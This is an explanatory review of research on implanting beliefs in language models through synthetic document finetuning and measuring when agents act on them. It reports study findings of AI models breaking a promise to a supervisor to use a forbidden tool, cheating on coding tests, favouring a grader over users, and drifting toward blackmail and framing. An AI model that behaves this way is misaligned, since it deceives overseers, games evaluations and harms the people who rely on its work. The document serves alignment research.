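# Varying how noticeable a cue is, to measure when language-model agents act on trained knowledge

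## Models that can state a fact but do not use it

A language model may correctly state a fact it learned in training when asked directly, but fail to use it during a longer task where the fact should change what it does. Whether it uses the fact depends in part on how noticeable the cue is. The cue might be a file name, a sentence in the instructions or a line of program output. Experimenters can vary how noticeable the cue is while keeping the rest of the task the same, and count how often the model acts on the fact.

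*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models write code to satisfy whatever process scores it. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, trained models on invented facts about who prefers which style of Python code. In early experiments, the models reliably stated these facts when asked directly but often did not draw on them in later coding tasks. The researchers treat this as a problem of saliency, meaning that the model has learned the fact but the task does not prompt the model to recall it.

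In their runs on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, they taught the invented facts to checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model from different points in its training. When asked directly, every checkpoint could name the style that the automated grader (the program that scores a model's answers during training) supposedly preferred, with almost no errors. They then set ten coding tasks with some conflict built in, such as pressure to falsify a compliance report. The earliest checkpoint's written reasoning correctly recalled the facts in at most 1.1 percent of samples on each task, and on several tasks it never did. The latest checkpoint recalled them more often, but still mentioned them in only about 11 percent of the samples where it reasoned longest. These percentages may well understate how often the knowledge had an effect, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

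### Knowledge in the weights and text in the prompt

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and reading their results. A coding agent, for example, lists the files in a folder, opens a few, edits one, runs the tests and reads the error messages. Everything it reads becomes part of the prompt, the text the model uses to produce its next step. After a few dozen steps the prompt may be very long, and the person who set the task wrote little of it.

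Information in the prompt is there word for word, so the model can draw on it at every step, though in practice it sometimes overlooks it. Trained knowledge is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model has no passage to reread. This knowledge affects the output only when the text at hand makes that likely. A cue, in this context, is anything in the prompt or the environment that could bring a piece of trained knowledge to bear on the task. The o3 percentages concern knowledge in the weights, but much of the research on overlooked information concerns text in the prompt, and it is not obvious that those results carry over.

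Knowledge that a model already has is poorly suited to such experiments because it is hard to establish how often the model met a given fact in training, or in what context. A model that fails to use the fact may have learned it badly, and one that seems to use it may be following a habit that happens to produce the same behavior. Experimenters therefore implant beliefs by training the model on a claim, often a false one, so that they know exactly what they taught it. They can then compare the model with one that never learned the claim, or with a copy that learned the opposite.

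Writing the claim into the prompt would take far less work. Højmark and colleagues decided against it because their claims were false and often silly, so a model reading them in a prompt would probably disbelieve them, and because a capable model may interpret a stated preference as a test. This method is also unsuitable for studying recall, since the model doesn't have to recall a claim that is already in its prompt.

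### Synthetic document finetuning

The usual way to implant a belief in a model is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Most of what follows builds on the recipe that Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed in *Believe It or Not*, which Højmark and colleagues adapted.

The work starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, because a false claim on its own leaves obvious questions unanswered. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, a reader would want to know how that affected the length of the year. Højmark and colleagues wrote 24 such descriptions, covering four authorities (the grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), three choices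 of code style, and both possible preferences on each choice.

A language model then breaks the description into single facts and generates the documents from them. In Slocum and colleagues' pipeline, the model first proposes types of document, such as news articles or textbooks, and then ideas for documents of each type. It then writes the full texts, critiques them and revises them once. A second round of revision brought no further gain. One of Højmark and colleagues' documents is a training manual for a workshop on aviation software that includes an invented EU statute, fines, certification times and exercises in rewriting forbidden code. Højmark and colleagues checked their descriptions by hand to make sure they covered what each authority wants without describing AI models doing it. Otherwise a trained model might just imitate the models in the documents, and its behaviour would not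 show how it responds to the belief.

Training on paraphrases of a claim is enough to produce a model that can state it, but training on more varied documents produces a model that is considerably better at using it. Slocum and colleagues held the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, starting from plain paraphrases of the original description. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but it helped a great deal on tasks that required the model to apply the claim or reason from its consequences.

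The last step is finetuning, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the documents, as in its original training on raw text. Both teams mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, though the o3 checkpoints received full finetuning.

| | Slocum and colleagues | Højmark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
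| Synthetic documents per invented world | 40,000 | about 4,600 |
| Average length | about 500 tokens | about 2,200 tokens |
| Synthetic text per invented world | about 20 million tokens | about 10 million tokens |
| Ordinary web text added | 40,000 documents | none |
| Special prefix on each document | yes | no |

Højmark and colleagues trained each model on two opposed sets of documents, one for each of two authorities, so the total was again about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues found that far less can be enough, with belief starting to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, though implausible claims needed more. SDF did well on their tests of belief depth, which check whether a model applies a claim and defends it when challenged, except on claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world.

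### Why the standard recipe holds the fact back

The last two rows of the table address the reverse of Apollo's problem. A model that has just read thousands of documents on one subject tends to bring that subject up. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had easily passed its regulatory review. A model trained this way may offer Relyvrio as its leading example when asked only how the US regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. In the 2025 post *narrow finetuning is different*, Alex Cloud and Stewart Slocum describe how this tendency spoiled an attempt to build practice models for auditors. The auditors were supposed to have to search for the implanted fact, but they found the task too easy.

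The bias also appears in the model's internal activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after finetuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations makes it write text that resembles the finetuning data. An automated investigator with access to these differences was more than 30 times as successful at identifying specific details of the training as one that could only question the model.

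Slocum and colleagues use two countermeasures. The simpler one is to mix the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web documents. The web documents have nothing to do with the claim, so a general tendency to bring up its subject makes the model's predictions on them worse.

The other is a prefix, DOCTAG, which they put at the start of every synthetic document and mask from the training loss. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, ordinary training lowers the sum, over all positions t, of

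−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

With the prefix d in front, training lowers the sum of

−log p(xₜ | d, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

and the term for predicting d itself drops out. The model thus learns to write about the invented world after it has seen d, and it never learns to produce d. In ordinary use d is absent, so the fact mostly stays out of unrelated conversation even though the model has absorbed it. The masking does some work here: when Slocum and colleagues kept the prefix but trained on it too, belief in the claim weakened on several tests. With both countermeasures in place, their models mentioned the fact much less often in distantly related answers and could hardly ever identify what they had recently learned. They still mentioned it somewhat more than an untouched model would, and the depth of belief suffered little.

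This restraint was a problem for Højmark and colleagues, who wanted the belief to come up unprompted in coding tasks, which contain no DOCTAG. They dropped the prefix and the web text, and describe these as the only two essential choices in their recipe for the measurement. The direction of the effect is well supported, since Slocum and colleagues found that removing the web text raised the rate of unprompted mentions. But that experiment counted mentions in conversation, which are fairly different from changes in the code an agent writes.

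Without the countermeasures, a model more readily identifies the fact as something recently trained into it, and a model that suspects a fact may not act on it. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 samples for written signs of such suspicion and found one, in which a model that had earlier learned to cheat on coding tests considered whether the grading rule was a red herring. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a scan cannot detect suspicion that a model never writes down.

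SDF also sometimes leaves a model unable to end its answers properly, so they trail off into garbled text, and the researchers had to discard those samples. A subtler side effect appeared when they trained an early o3 checkpoint on documents about its grader. One version described a grader that rewarded honesty, and the other described one that rewarded finishing the task at any cost. After training on either version, the checkpoint broke a promise to its supervisor less often than before. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, whichever grader they described. Mixing in web text might have reduced this effect, but the o3 runs didn't include any.

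The new recipe did not solve the original problem either. The low o3 percentages given earlier come from models trained without either countermeasure, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that more complex environments are generally worse at eliciting implanted beliefs.

### An accessible belief and a noticeable cue

A model may therefore fail to use a trained fact either because training left the belief hard to retrieve or because the task contains little that points to it. Both research teams use "salience" mainly to discuss the trained belief, but it is clearer to call that property accessibility and reserve salience for the cue. A cue's salience is how likely its presentation is to make the model consider the knowledge, with the cue's content, its relevance and the difficulty of the task held fixed.

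Accessibility varies by degree and depends on what else the model has learned. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please OpenAI's leadership. They then taught it that EU law prefers one way of building lists in Python and that the leadership prefers another. The model was right 27 percent of the time when asked directly what EU law prefers. When they trained the same starting model on only the documents about EU law, it was right every time, so the competing preference had interfered.

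The two teams' tasks differed in how strongly they cued the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues, using the full standard recipe, found that agents used implanted facts at high rates. One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, and they tested it with tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, which is hard to do without choosing a temperature. A request for a short Python function contains no such cue to what European regulators think about loops. The comparison is loose because the models and facts differed, and because Slocum and colleagues left out answers that revealed neither belief, which would include some cases where a fact went unused. Still, it suggests that a belief can look well integrated in one study and dormant in another because of what the tasks contained.

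An experiment on cues needs to fix the training recipe in advance and test every version of the cue on the same trained model. Otherwise, differences in training will look like differences in salience. Training should make the belief moderately accessible, because a more noticeable cue cannot increase the use of a belief that already appears in every answer, and even strong cues may fail to elicit one that is barely accessible.

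### A coding agent and a file that mentions a law

One of Højmark and colleagues' invented worlds lends itself to a worked example. In it, the EU's Digital Code Clarity Act, which does not exist, requires programmers to build lists with explicit for-loops. Python also allows a compact form called a list comprehension. The two snippets below do the same thing:

```python
# list comprehension
names = [c.name for c in customers if c.active]

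# explicit for-loop
names = []
for c in customers:
    if c.active:
        names.append(c.name)
```

Suppose a coding agent has learned about the Act through SDF. Its task is to add a function that returns the names of active customers, and either form passes the tests. A release notes file in its workspace contains the sentence "This service falls under the Digital Code Clarity Act." Nothing in the workspace explains what the Act requires. To write the loop because of the Act, the agent has to read the file, connect the Act's name to what it learned in training, and recognize that the Act applies to the code it is about to write.

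The law suits the purpose because it seldom comes up unprompted, so a cue has plenty of room to make a difference. Højmark and colleagues included EU law as the authority they expected to be least salient in coding, and on the four coding evaluations where they counted such references, their o3 checkpoints hardly ever mentioned it in their reasoning. However, a model that had never read about the Act might still infer from the word "clarity" in its name that spelled-out loops are the safer choice, so the same file also has to go to an agent without the implanted belief.

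## What counts as acting on a trained belief

An experimenter can look for a trained belief in the model's answer to a direct question, in what it writes unprompted during a task, and in what it does. A coding agent that has learned about the Digital Code Clarity Act shows recall if it correctly answers, when asked, that the Act requires explicit loops. It shows an unprompted mention if it brings up the Act in its reasoning while writing the function for active customers. It shows a changed action if it writes a loop where it would have written a comprehension had it learned something else about the Act.

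Each of these can occur without the others. The o3 checkpoints could state their implanted facts almost without error but rarely mentioned them while working on tasks. A model can also mention a belief and act against it. Højmark and colleagues publish part of a run in which a late o3 checkpoint had learned that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty and that the grader rewards finishing the task. In its reasoning, the model correctly recalls that leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then considers how the grader would mark the attempt, and breaks its promise. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

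Even on a direct question, a model's score depends on more than memory. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership named the EU's preference correctly only 27 percent of the time. Højmark and colleagues repeated that test and had another model sort the 312 answers by how they went wrong. The trained model was correct in 31 percent of them. In 33 percent, it swapped the two authorities' preferences. In another 18 percent, it recalled both preferences correctly but gave the leadership's anyway, after reasoning about what leadership would want. Across all the categories, it recalled both preferences in about 41 percent of its answers, so its score understates how often it had access to the EU's preference.

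An agent acts on a belief if the same model would behave differently if it held a different belief. An agent that writes loops out of habit is not acting on what it learned about the Act, even though the Act requires a loop.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues' tests measure how closely an implanted fact resembles one the model learned in its original training, which is a slightly different question. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The facts fall into four classes, according to how much of the model's existing knowledge they contradict.

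| Class of fact | What it contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Reports of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, on inspection | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
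| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared SDF with two other ways of implanting a fact. One was a system prompt arguing for the claim, the most convincing of 20 written by a Claude model. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes the weights associated with a single statement.

Their tests of generality check whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. In the downstream tasks, the model has tools and a realistic job, such as the smart-oven code for the model that believes cakes bake at 450°F. Questions about causal implications concern a consequence of the fact, such as the safety rules in a commercial bakery. Fermi estimates are rough calculations that would come out differently if the fact were true. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet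 judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better.

SDF and the system prompt did well on all three tests, though less well on the downstream tasks when the fact was egregious. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. This is a fairly strong result for SDF, because a job with tools looks nothing like the documents the model trained on. But the unmodified model also scored high on events after its knowledge cutoff, so a response can fit a belief that the model never learned. Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising real events, so the false versions, in which the events never happened, already seemed more likely.

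The robustness tests challenge the model's belief. In one, an instruction tells the model that it was finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Another asks the model to find the error in a passage that assumes the fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the fact over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often abandoned the belief, while the SDF models mostly kept it, again with exceptions among the egregious facts. Some SDF models tried to persuade their opponent that the fact was true. Letting a model reason for longer also made little difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens in the Qwen model tested.

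The remaining tests use linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 ordinary true-or-false questions and applied it to the implanted facts. For both SDF and prompting, it usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test, they trained the probe on 20 false and 20 true implanted facts in a smaller Llama model, each time holding out one topic for testing. This probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all those set after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. Slocum and colleagues warn that the probe's success does not prove that the model disbelieves the false facts. For instance, the synthetic documents contain more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that difference.

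These tests can give different results on whether the same model believes a claim. After SDF on the inverse cube law, a model uses the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a passage that states the law, it correctly identifies the law as false. Experimenters studying agents therefore need to measure behaviour in the agent's own task, even if the model has passed every test of belief depth.

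### Models that pass belief tests and behave otherwise

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a model that passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, then developed in the opposite direction from what its apparent belief would predict. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests this way tend to behave worse in unrelated situations too. Telling the model in a prompt during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this spread. Jose and Stastny asked whether the same message would work if the model had learned it beforehand through SDF.

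Llama 3.3 70B Instruct was trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that present cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then expressed this view more than the original model did in every evaluation, including the adversarial prompt and the debate. It also judged its own cheating more favourably. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail.

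Jose and Stastny scored the resulting models on ten measures of bad behaviour, including a scenario that tempts the model to use blackmail and one where it can frame a colleague. Models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four training runs, while models that had learned to cheat without reading them scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five. A permutation test gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs. The documents had already made the model somewhat more prone to blackmail before any reinforcement learning, but the difference remains without the blackmail scenario (p = 0.016). Putting the message in the training prompt still worked.

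In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used SDF to link cheating with a consequentialist outlook, a connection the original model did not appear to have. After learning to cheat, this model did give more consequentialist answers to moral questions. They conclude that SDF can form a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad behaviour in general.

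This result is only indirectly relevant to a coding agent and a statute. It concerns how later training changed the model, not what the model chose within a task, and it comes from one model and one training environment. A model could also sincerely hold that cheating is acceptable and still associate cheaters with other bad conduct. The result supports a narrower lesson, that a good score on belief tests does not justify predictions about behaviour the tests left out. It is also a reason to use invented subjects in cue experiments, such as the Digital Code Clarity Act, because the model has no older associations with them for the documents to overcome.

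*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds a gap between information and action within a single decision, though in this case the information was in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid in which it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step the model saw the whole grid in text and chose one of four directions. The researchers collected 3,194 such decisions.

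They estimated the model's belief about its situation, q, with probes for its position, the key and the door. They also fitted a value g to each situation from the model's own choices, on the assumption that it tends to move towards situations it prefers. If T(s, a) is the situation that follows from action a in situation s, the belief–action gap for the action actually taken, a*, is

R = maxₐ E[g(T(s, a))] − E[g(T(s, a*))],

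where E is the average over the situations s that q treats as possible. A gap of zero means that no other action looked better given the estimated belief. When the researchers forced the model to choose before it had reasoned, the mean gap was 0.467. After reasoning it was 0.268.

After reasoning, the model's choice was more consistent with its estimated belief, even though that belief was more diffuse. The probes recovered the situation less well, and their accuracy on whether the model held the key fell from 100 to 89.5 percent, so reasoning does not appear to have helped by making the belief more accurate. In three failures that the researchers examined as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway.

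The size of the gap depends on the fitted values, which are weak predictors of the model's choices. Before reasoning, they were correct in only 29.2 percent of test cases, where guessing among four directions would give 25 percent. Some of the 0.467 may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the model's preferences. After reasoning, the fitted values were correct in 45.2 percent of cases, so part of the improvement in R could come from a better estimate. The three blocked moves do not depend on them, but three cases can only show that the split occurs.

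Okcu and colleagues also found that a model can settle on a decision before its written reasoning shows it. They interrupted the model at many points and forced it to choose. In 753 decisions where the reasoning identifiably committed to a direction, the forced choice had nearly always settled before that commitment appeared, by a median of 523 tokens. If something similar happens in coding, an experimenter who counts mentions of a belief may miss one that has already influenced the code.

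In a clinical study from 2026, a probe on a model's activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2 percent, which is the chance that the probe scores a random hazard above a random harmless case. The model's own output flagged only 45.1 percent of the hazards. These figures are not directly comparable, because an AUROC summarizes every possible threshold for raising an alarm, while the model's answers reflect just one. A high threshold can miss many hazards even when the ranking is excellent. A probe may also extract information that the model never uses when it writes its answer. It is therefore safer to say that the information was available than that the model knew about a hazard and did not report it.

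### Why one rate is not enough

If the coding agent writes loops in 80 percent of its functions after learning about the Act, that figure alone is very little evidence that the agent is acting on what it learned, because it may have written loops just as often before.

Comparing the agent with the model before SDF helps, but SDF changes more than the belief it targets. Højmark and colleagues found this with the honesty documents mentioned earlier. In their coding task, the agent needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and the supervisor grants those rights only if the agent promises never to use that tool. An early o3 checkpoint broke its promise and used the tool to finish the job in 40 percent of runs after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 24 percent after learning that the grader rewards honesty. Both rates are well below the rate before SDF.

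The documents may themselves make the model more honest, because both versions make honesty prominent, as a demand of either the grader or the leadership. This suspected side effect is a simpler explanation for the gap between the 40 percent and that baseline than the idea that a model becomes more honest when it learns that its grader rewards finishing by any means. Both copies of the model were exposed to this emphasis on honesty, so the difference between 40 and 24 percent is more informative than the difference between either figure and the baseline.

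The natural design is to train two copies of a model on opposite beliefs, such as that EU law requires loops or that it requires comprehensions, and compare them. Højmark and colleagues began with this single-authority comparison, using models they had trained to please a particular authority. They expected the code to change most when the documents described that authority's preferences, but it changed by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

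The models' reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, having learned that EU law favors comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want its code to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, meaning that teaching a model what one authority prefers changes what it believes about another. It may partly be a quirk of SDF, but the inference is also reasonable. A model whose only goal is to help its users might well infer that they like whatever the grader rewards.

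Belief transfer spoiled the measurement because the researchers wanted to know whom the model was trying to please. It is less of a problem if the goal is only to find out whether the agent uses what it learned about the Act. A model that writes comprehensions because it presumes its employer obeys the law is still acting on its belief about the law. The one-authority comparison detects this but doesn't show how the belief led to the code.

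### Setting two authorities against each other

To test which authority's preferences the model follows, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of it on documents about two authorities with opposite preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, it can't be because the model assumes that users share the grader's taste, since the documents describe their preferences as opposite. The two authorities have the same number of documents and almost the same number of tokens, and the researchers tried to keep the documents similar in structure, variety and tone.

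Let G be the grader, D the other authority and f a feature of the code, such as a comprehension. R is the share of valid samples that contain f. The contrastive gap in log-odds is

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In the honesty experiment, f is breaking the promise and D is the leadership. At the late o3 checkpoint, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards completion broke its promise in 87 percent of runs, a logit of ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90. The copy trained to believe that the grader rewards honesty broke it in 9 percent, a logit of ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31. The gap is about 4.2. At the early checkpoint, the two logits are −0.41 and −1.15, a gap of about 0.75.

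| Checkpoint | Promise broken: grader rewards completion | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

Log-odds help because percentages have a ceiling. A model that already uses double quotes 97 percent of the time can increase that rate by at most 3 percentage points, however strongly it responds to a grader that prefers them. Log-odds have no upper limit, and an increase of one unit always multiplies the odds by the same factor, so changes are easier to average across features with very different starting rates.

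A rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent would give an infinite logit. Højmark and colleagues avoid this by estimating the rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of occurrences in n samples. For example, 0 occurrences in 300 samples give an estimated rate of 1/302.

The scale also magnifies small differences near the ends. A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 2.3 units, about three times the gap at the early checkpoint, though it changes only 9 answers in 1,000. Estimates near the ends are also noisy. On the broken-promise task, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 almost never wrapped its code in error handling, whatever it had learned, so its average gap was very uncertain. Højmark and colleagues repeated their main analysis of o3 with plain differences in rates and found the same trend. Anyone who measures a weak cue should report both scales.

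The main analysis used three neutral style choices: loops or comprehensions, single or double quotes, and catching errors or letting the program fail. For each of four o3 checkpoints, the researchers trained 36 models, covering every style choice, all six pairs of authorities and both directions of each conflict, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against each of the other three authorities, with a posterior probability that rounds to 1. The gaps among those three changed much less. The honesty result also held on another task, where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. All these results come from a single training run of one model family.

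### Checking the method on models with a known loyalty

To check that the method does not produce a gap in the grader's favour for every model, Højmark and colleagues built three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known loyalties, one to the grader, one to the users and one to OpenAI's leadership. They placed the model in workspaces where the three authorities' documents disagreed, told it which authority to serve, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then had the reasoning in those runs rewritten so that the model seemed to want to please the authority for its own sake, and trained the model on the result.

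On short Python problems, the method recovered all three loyalties. For the model loyal to the grader, reversing the grader's and users' preferences changed the rate of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. On the other three sets of tasks, the method recovered the loyalties to the grader and the leadership, but not the loyalty to users. In all three of these sets, when users and the grader disagreed, the user-loyal model's gaps leaned slightly towards the grader.

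The researchers blame the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-loyal version had learned its role least well. When asked directly whom it served, it named the users 82 percent of the time, while the other two versions named their own authority 94 and 99 percent of the time. Its gaps had moved towards users on all four sets of tasks compared with the original model. Earlier attempts had also come closer to the right answer as the researchers added training data.

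These explanations are plausible, but the researchers could offer them only because they knew the right answer. If they had seen the same gaps in an unfamiliar model, they would have concluded that it prioritized the grader slightly over users. How a gap changes between related models, upward or downward, therefore seems more trustworthy than the sign of a small gap in one model.

SDF also weakened the loyalties it was supposed to reveal. Before SDF, each model served its own authority in about 70 percent of the held-out workspace tasks, and afterwards in 37 to 46 percent. Each model still served its own authority considerably more often than the other two, so the comparison remained usable, but the models tested were somewhat different from the models of interest.

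A test on models that the researchers had not trained gave better results. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat on coding tests. One would expect such models to give more weight to grading than the originals, and the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was larger, rising from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized its training more than Kimi K2.5 had.

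### Shared effects cancel, unequal ones remain

A simple model makes it easier to see what the subtraction removes. Let b be the log-odds of writing f after SDF, apart from any effect of the opposing preferences. It includes the model's habits and whatever the documents do to both copies alike. Suppose that believing the grader wants f adds g, that believing the grader wants the opposite subtracts g, and that the other authority's preference works the same way with strength d. The two copies then have log-odds of

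b + g − d and b − g + d,

and the gap between them is 2(g − d). The shared term b drops out. If both sets of honesty documents made the early checkpoint equally reluctant to break a promise, that reluctance contributes nothing to the 0.75.

The shared effect cancels fully only if it is equal in both copies and additive on the log-odds scale. If reading about honesty affects a model more when it also believes the grader rewards honesty, the extra effect stays in the gap.

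The subtraction also doesn't show which of the two beliefs changed the model's behavior. At the late checkpoint, one copy broke its promise in 87 percent of runs, close to the rate before SDF, while the other copy's rate fell to 9 percent. Learning that the grader rewards completion may have had no effect, because the model already assumed this, or it may have offset a general push towards honesty like the one at the early checkpoint. The gap would be 4.2 in either case.

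The formula also shows a drawback of using the two-authority design to study cues. When g and d are equal, the gap is zero, whether the model ignores both beliefs or weighs both heavily and finds them balanced. Suppose an agent somewhat favours the grader, and a file in its workspace reminds it of EU law. If the reminder works, d increases and the gap shrinks. An experimenter who used the gap to measure how much the agent uses trained knowledge would wrongly conclude that the reminder had made it use less. With a single authority, the gap is 2d, so it grows as the agent gives more weight to the law. The worked example therefore needs one copy that learned the Act requires loops and one that learned it requires comprehensions, with no second authority.

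The subtraction leaves some differences in place because they affect the authorities unequally. For example, a model may find it easier to believe that an automated grader rewards double quotes than that OpenAI's leadership cares about them, and the less believable preference would then have less influence. Højmark and colleagues had two o3 checkpoints rate how realistic the documents seemed. The later checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings to every authority's documents, and the drop was not specific to the grader's rivals. They acknowledge that a model's rating of a document in its prompt may not match how much it comes to believe the document through training.

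Chance differences between the two copies also remain, because the researchers trained each copy only once. When they trained one setting five times on gpt-oss-20b, with an earlier recipe, the final comprehension rates all fell between 82 and 86 percent. That spread is small compared with most of their gaps, but any two of those runs shared more than 80 percent of their documents, so independent runs would probably vary more. If each cue had its own trained model, a cue that changes behaviour by 5 points would be hard to distinguish from this noise. This is another reason to show every cue to the same two copies, because a quirk of either copy is then present at every level of the cue.

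The hardest distinction to draw is between how often a model recalls a belief and how much the belief then influences what it does. The late checkpoint's larger gap could mean that grading carries more weight in its decisions, or that it recalls what it learned more often. To check this in the experiments on code style, Højmark and colleagues kept only samples whose written reasoning recalled a taught preference correctly. In those samples, the gap still grew in the grader's favour, with a posterior probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. This is some evidence that more frequent recall does not fully explain the larger gap. However, the filter removed nearly all of the early checkpoint's samples on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, and the samples in which a model mentions a belief may be the ones in which it was going to act on it anyway.

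This ambiguity is easier to manage in a study of cues, because the two copies' dispositions stay fixed and only the release notes change. Comparing the two copies also partly addresses the concern about the Act's name. If the word "clarity" nudges any model towards loops, it nudges both copies and the effect cancels out, unless the word makes one copy more likely to recall that the Act requires loops and the other less likely to believe that a clarity law could require comprehensions.

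## Salience told apart from relevance, difficulty and information

An edit to the release notes can make the coding agent write more loops without making the Act more noticeable. For example, the edit might add a loop for the agent to copy, or a warning that inspectors audit the service. Counting loops doesn't distinguish these edits from one that only moves the Act's name to where the agent is more likely to notice it.

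### From the cue to the code

Let K be the piece of trained knowledge, in this case what the Act requires, and let p be the cue's presentation, such as its position in the file. The salience of p is

S(p) = P(the model considers K | p), with content, relevance and difficulty fixed.

Content is every claim the cue contains. Relevance is whether K, if true, changes which action is right or preferred. Difficulty is how hard that action is to work out and carry out once the agent takes K into account.

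The probability also depends on how accessible the belief is, so comparing presentations only makes sense within one trained copy. Social psychologists make a similar distinction. The textbook chapter *Salience and Accessibility Determine Which Expectations We Use* defines salience as a property of the features of the person being judged and accessibility as a property of the ideas in the observer's mind.

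An experimenter can't directly observe whether a model considered the Act. What is visible is the code, and between the sentence in the file and the loop in the code, five things have to happen:

1. The agent notices the cue. It opens the file, and the sentence affects what it computes next.
2. It recalls that the Act requires loops.
3. It judges that the Act bears on the function it is about to write.
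4. It credits both the cue and the belief, taking the sentence as genuine and the requirement as true.
5. It carries out the action and writes a working loop.

A clean salience manipulation changes only noticing and recall. The final count cannot confirm this, because changes at other stages can raise it by the same amount. In an invented example, the agent notices the sentence in 50 percent of runs, recalls the requirement in 80 percent of those, and then gets through the other three stages 60 percent of the time. The cue therefore leads to a loop in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24 percent of runs. Moving the sentence to the top of the file might raise noticing to 75 percent, which gives 36 percent. Adding a warning about fines might leave noticing and recall unchanged but raise the combined rate for the other stages to 90 percent, which also gives 36 percent.

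Multiplying the rates is valid as long as each rate counts only the runs that got through the earlier stages. Real runs don't always follow the order of the list, though. An agent may think of the Act before it opens the file, or open the file because it was already thinking about regulation. Running the task with no cue gives a rough idea of how often this happens.

### What research on human memory adds

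A good cue can bring back something a person seemed to have forgotten. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) read lists of words to 929 high-school students. They read the name of a category before the word or words that belonged to it, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half the students then had the category names on their answer sheets, and the other half had only numbered lines. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names increased recall by 19.8 words, or 126 percent, from about 16 words to about 36. The extra words must have been in memory all along. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible, which also describes the implanted facts in the o3 checkpoints.

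Tulving and Pearlstone argued that such a difference only shows a difference in accessibility if conditions stay the same until recall begins. Their students therefore learned the lists without knowing which kind of test they would take. All the students took a second test with the category names, but Tulving and Pearlstone left its results out of their main analysis because the first test might have altered what the students remembered. Language models avoid this problem because an experimenter can start a model from the same weights thousands of times, and no run affects the next.

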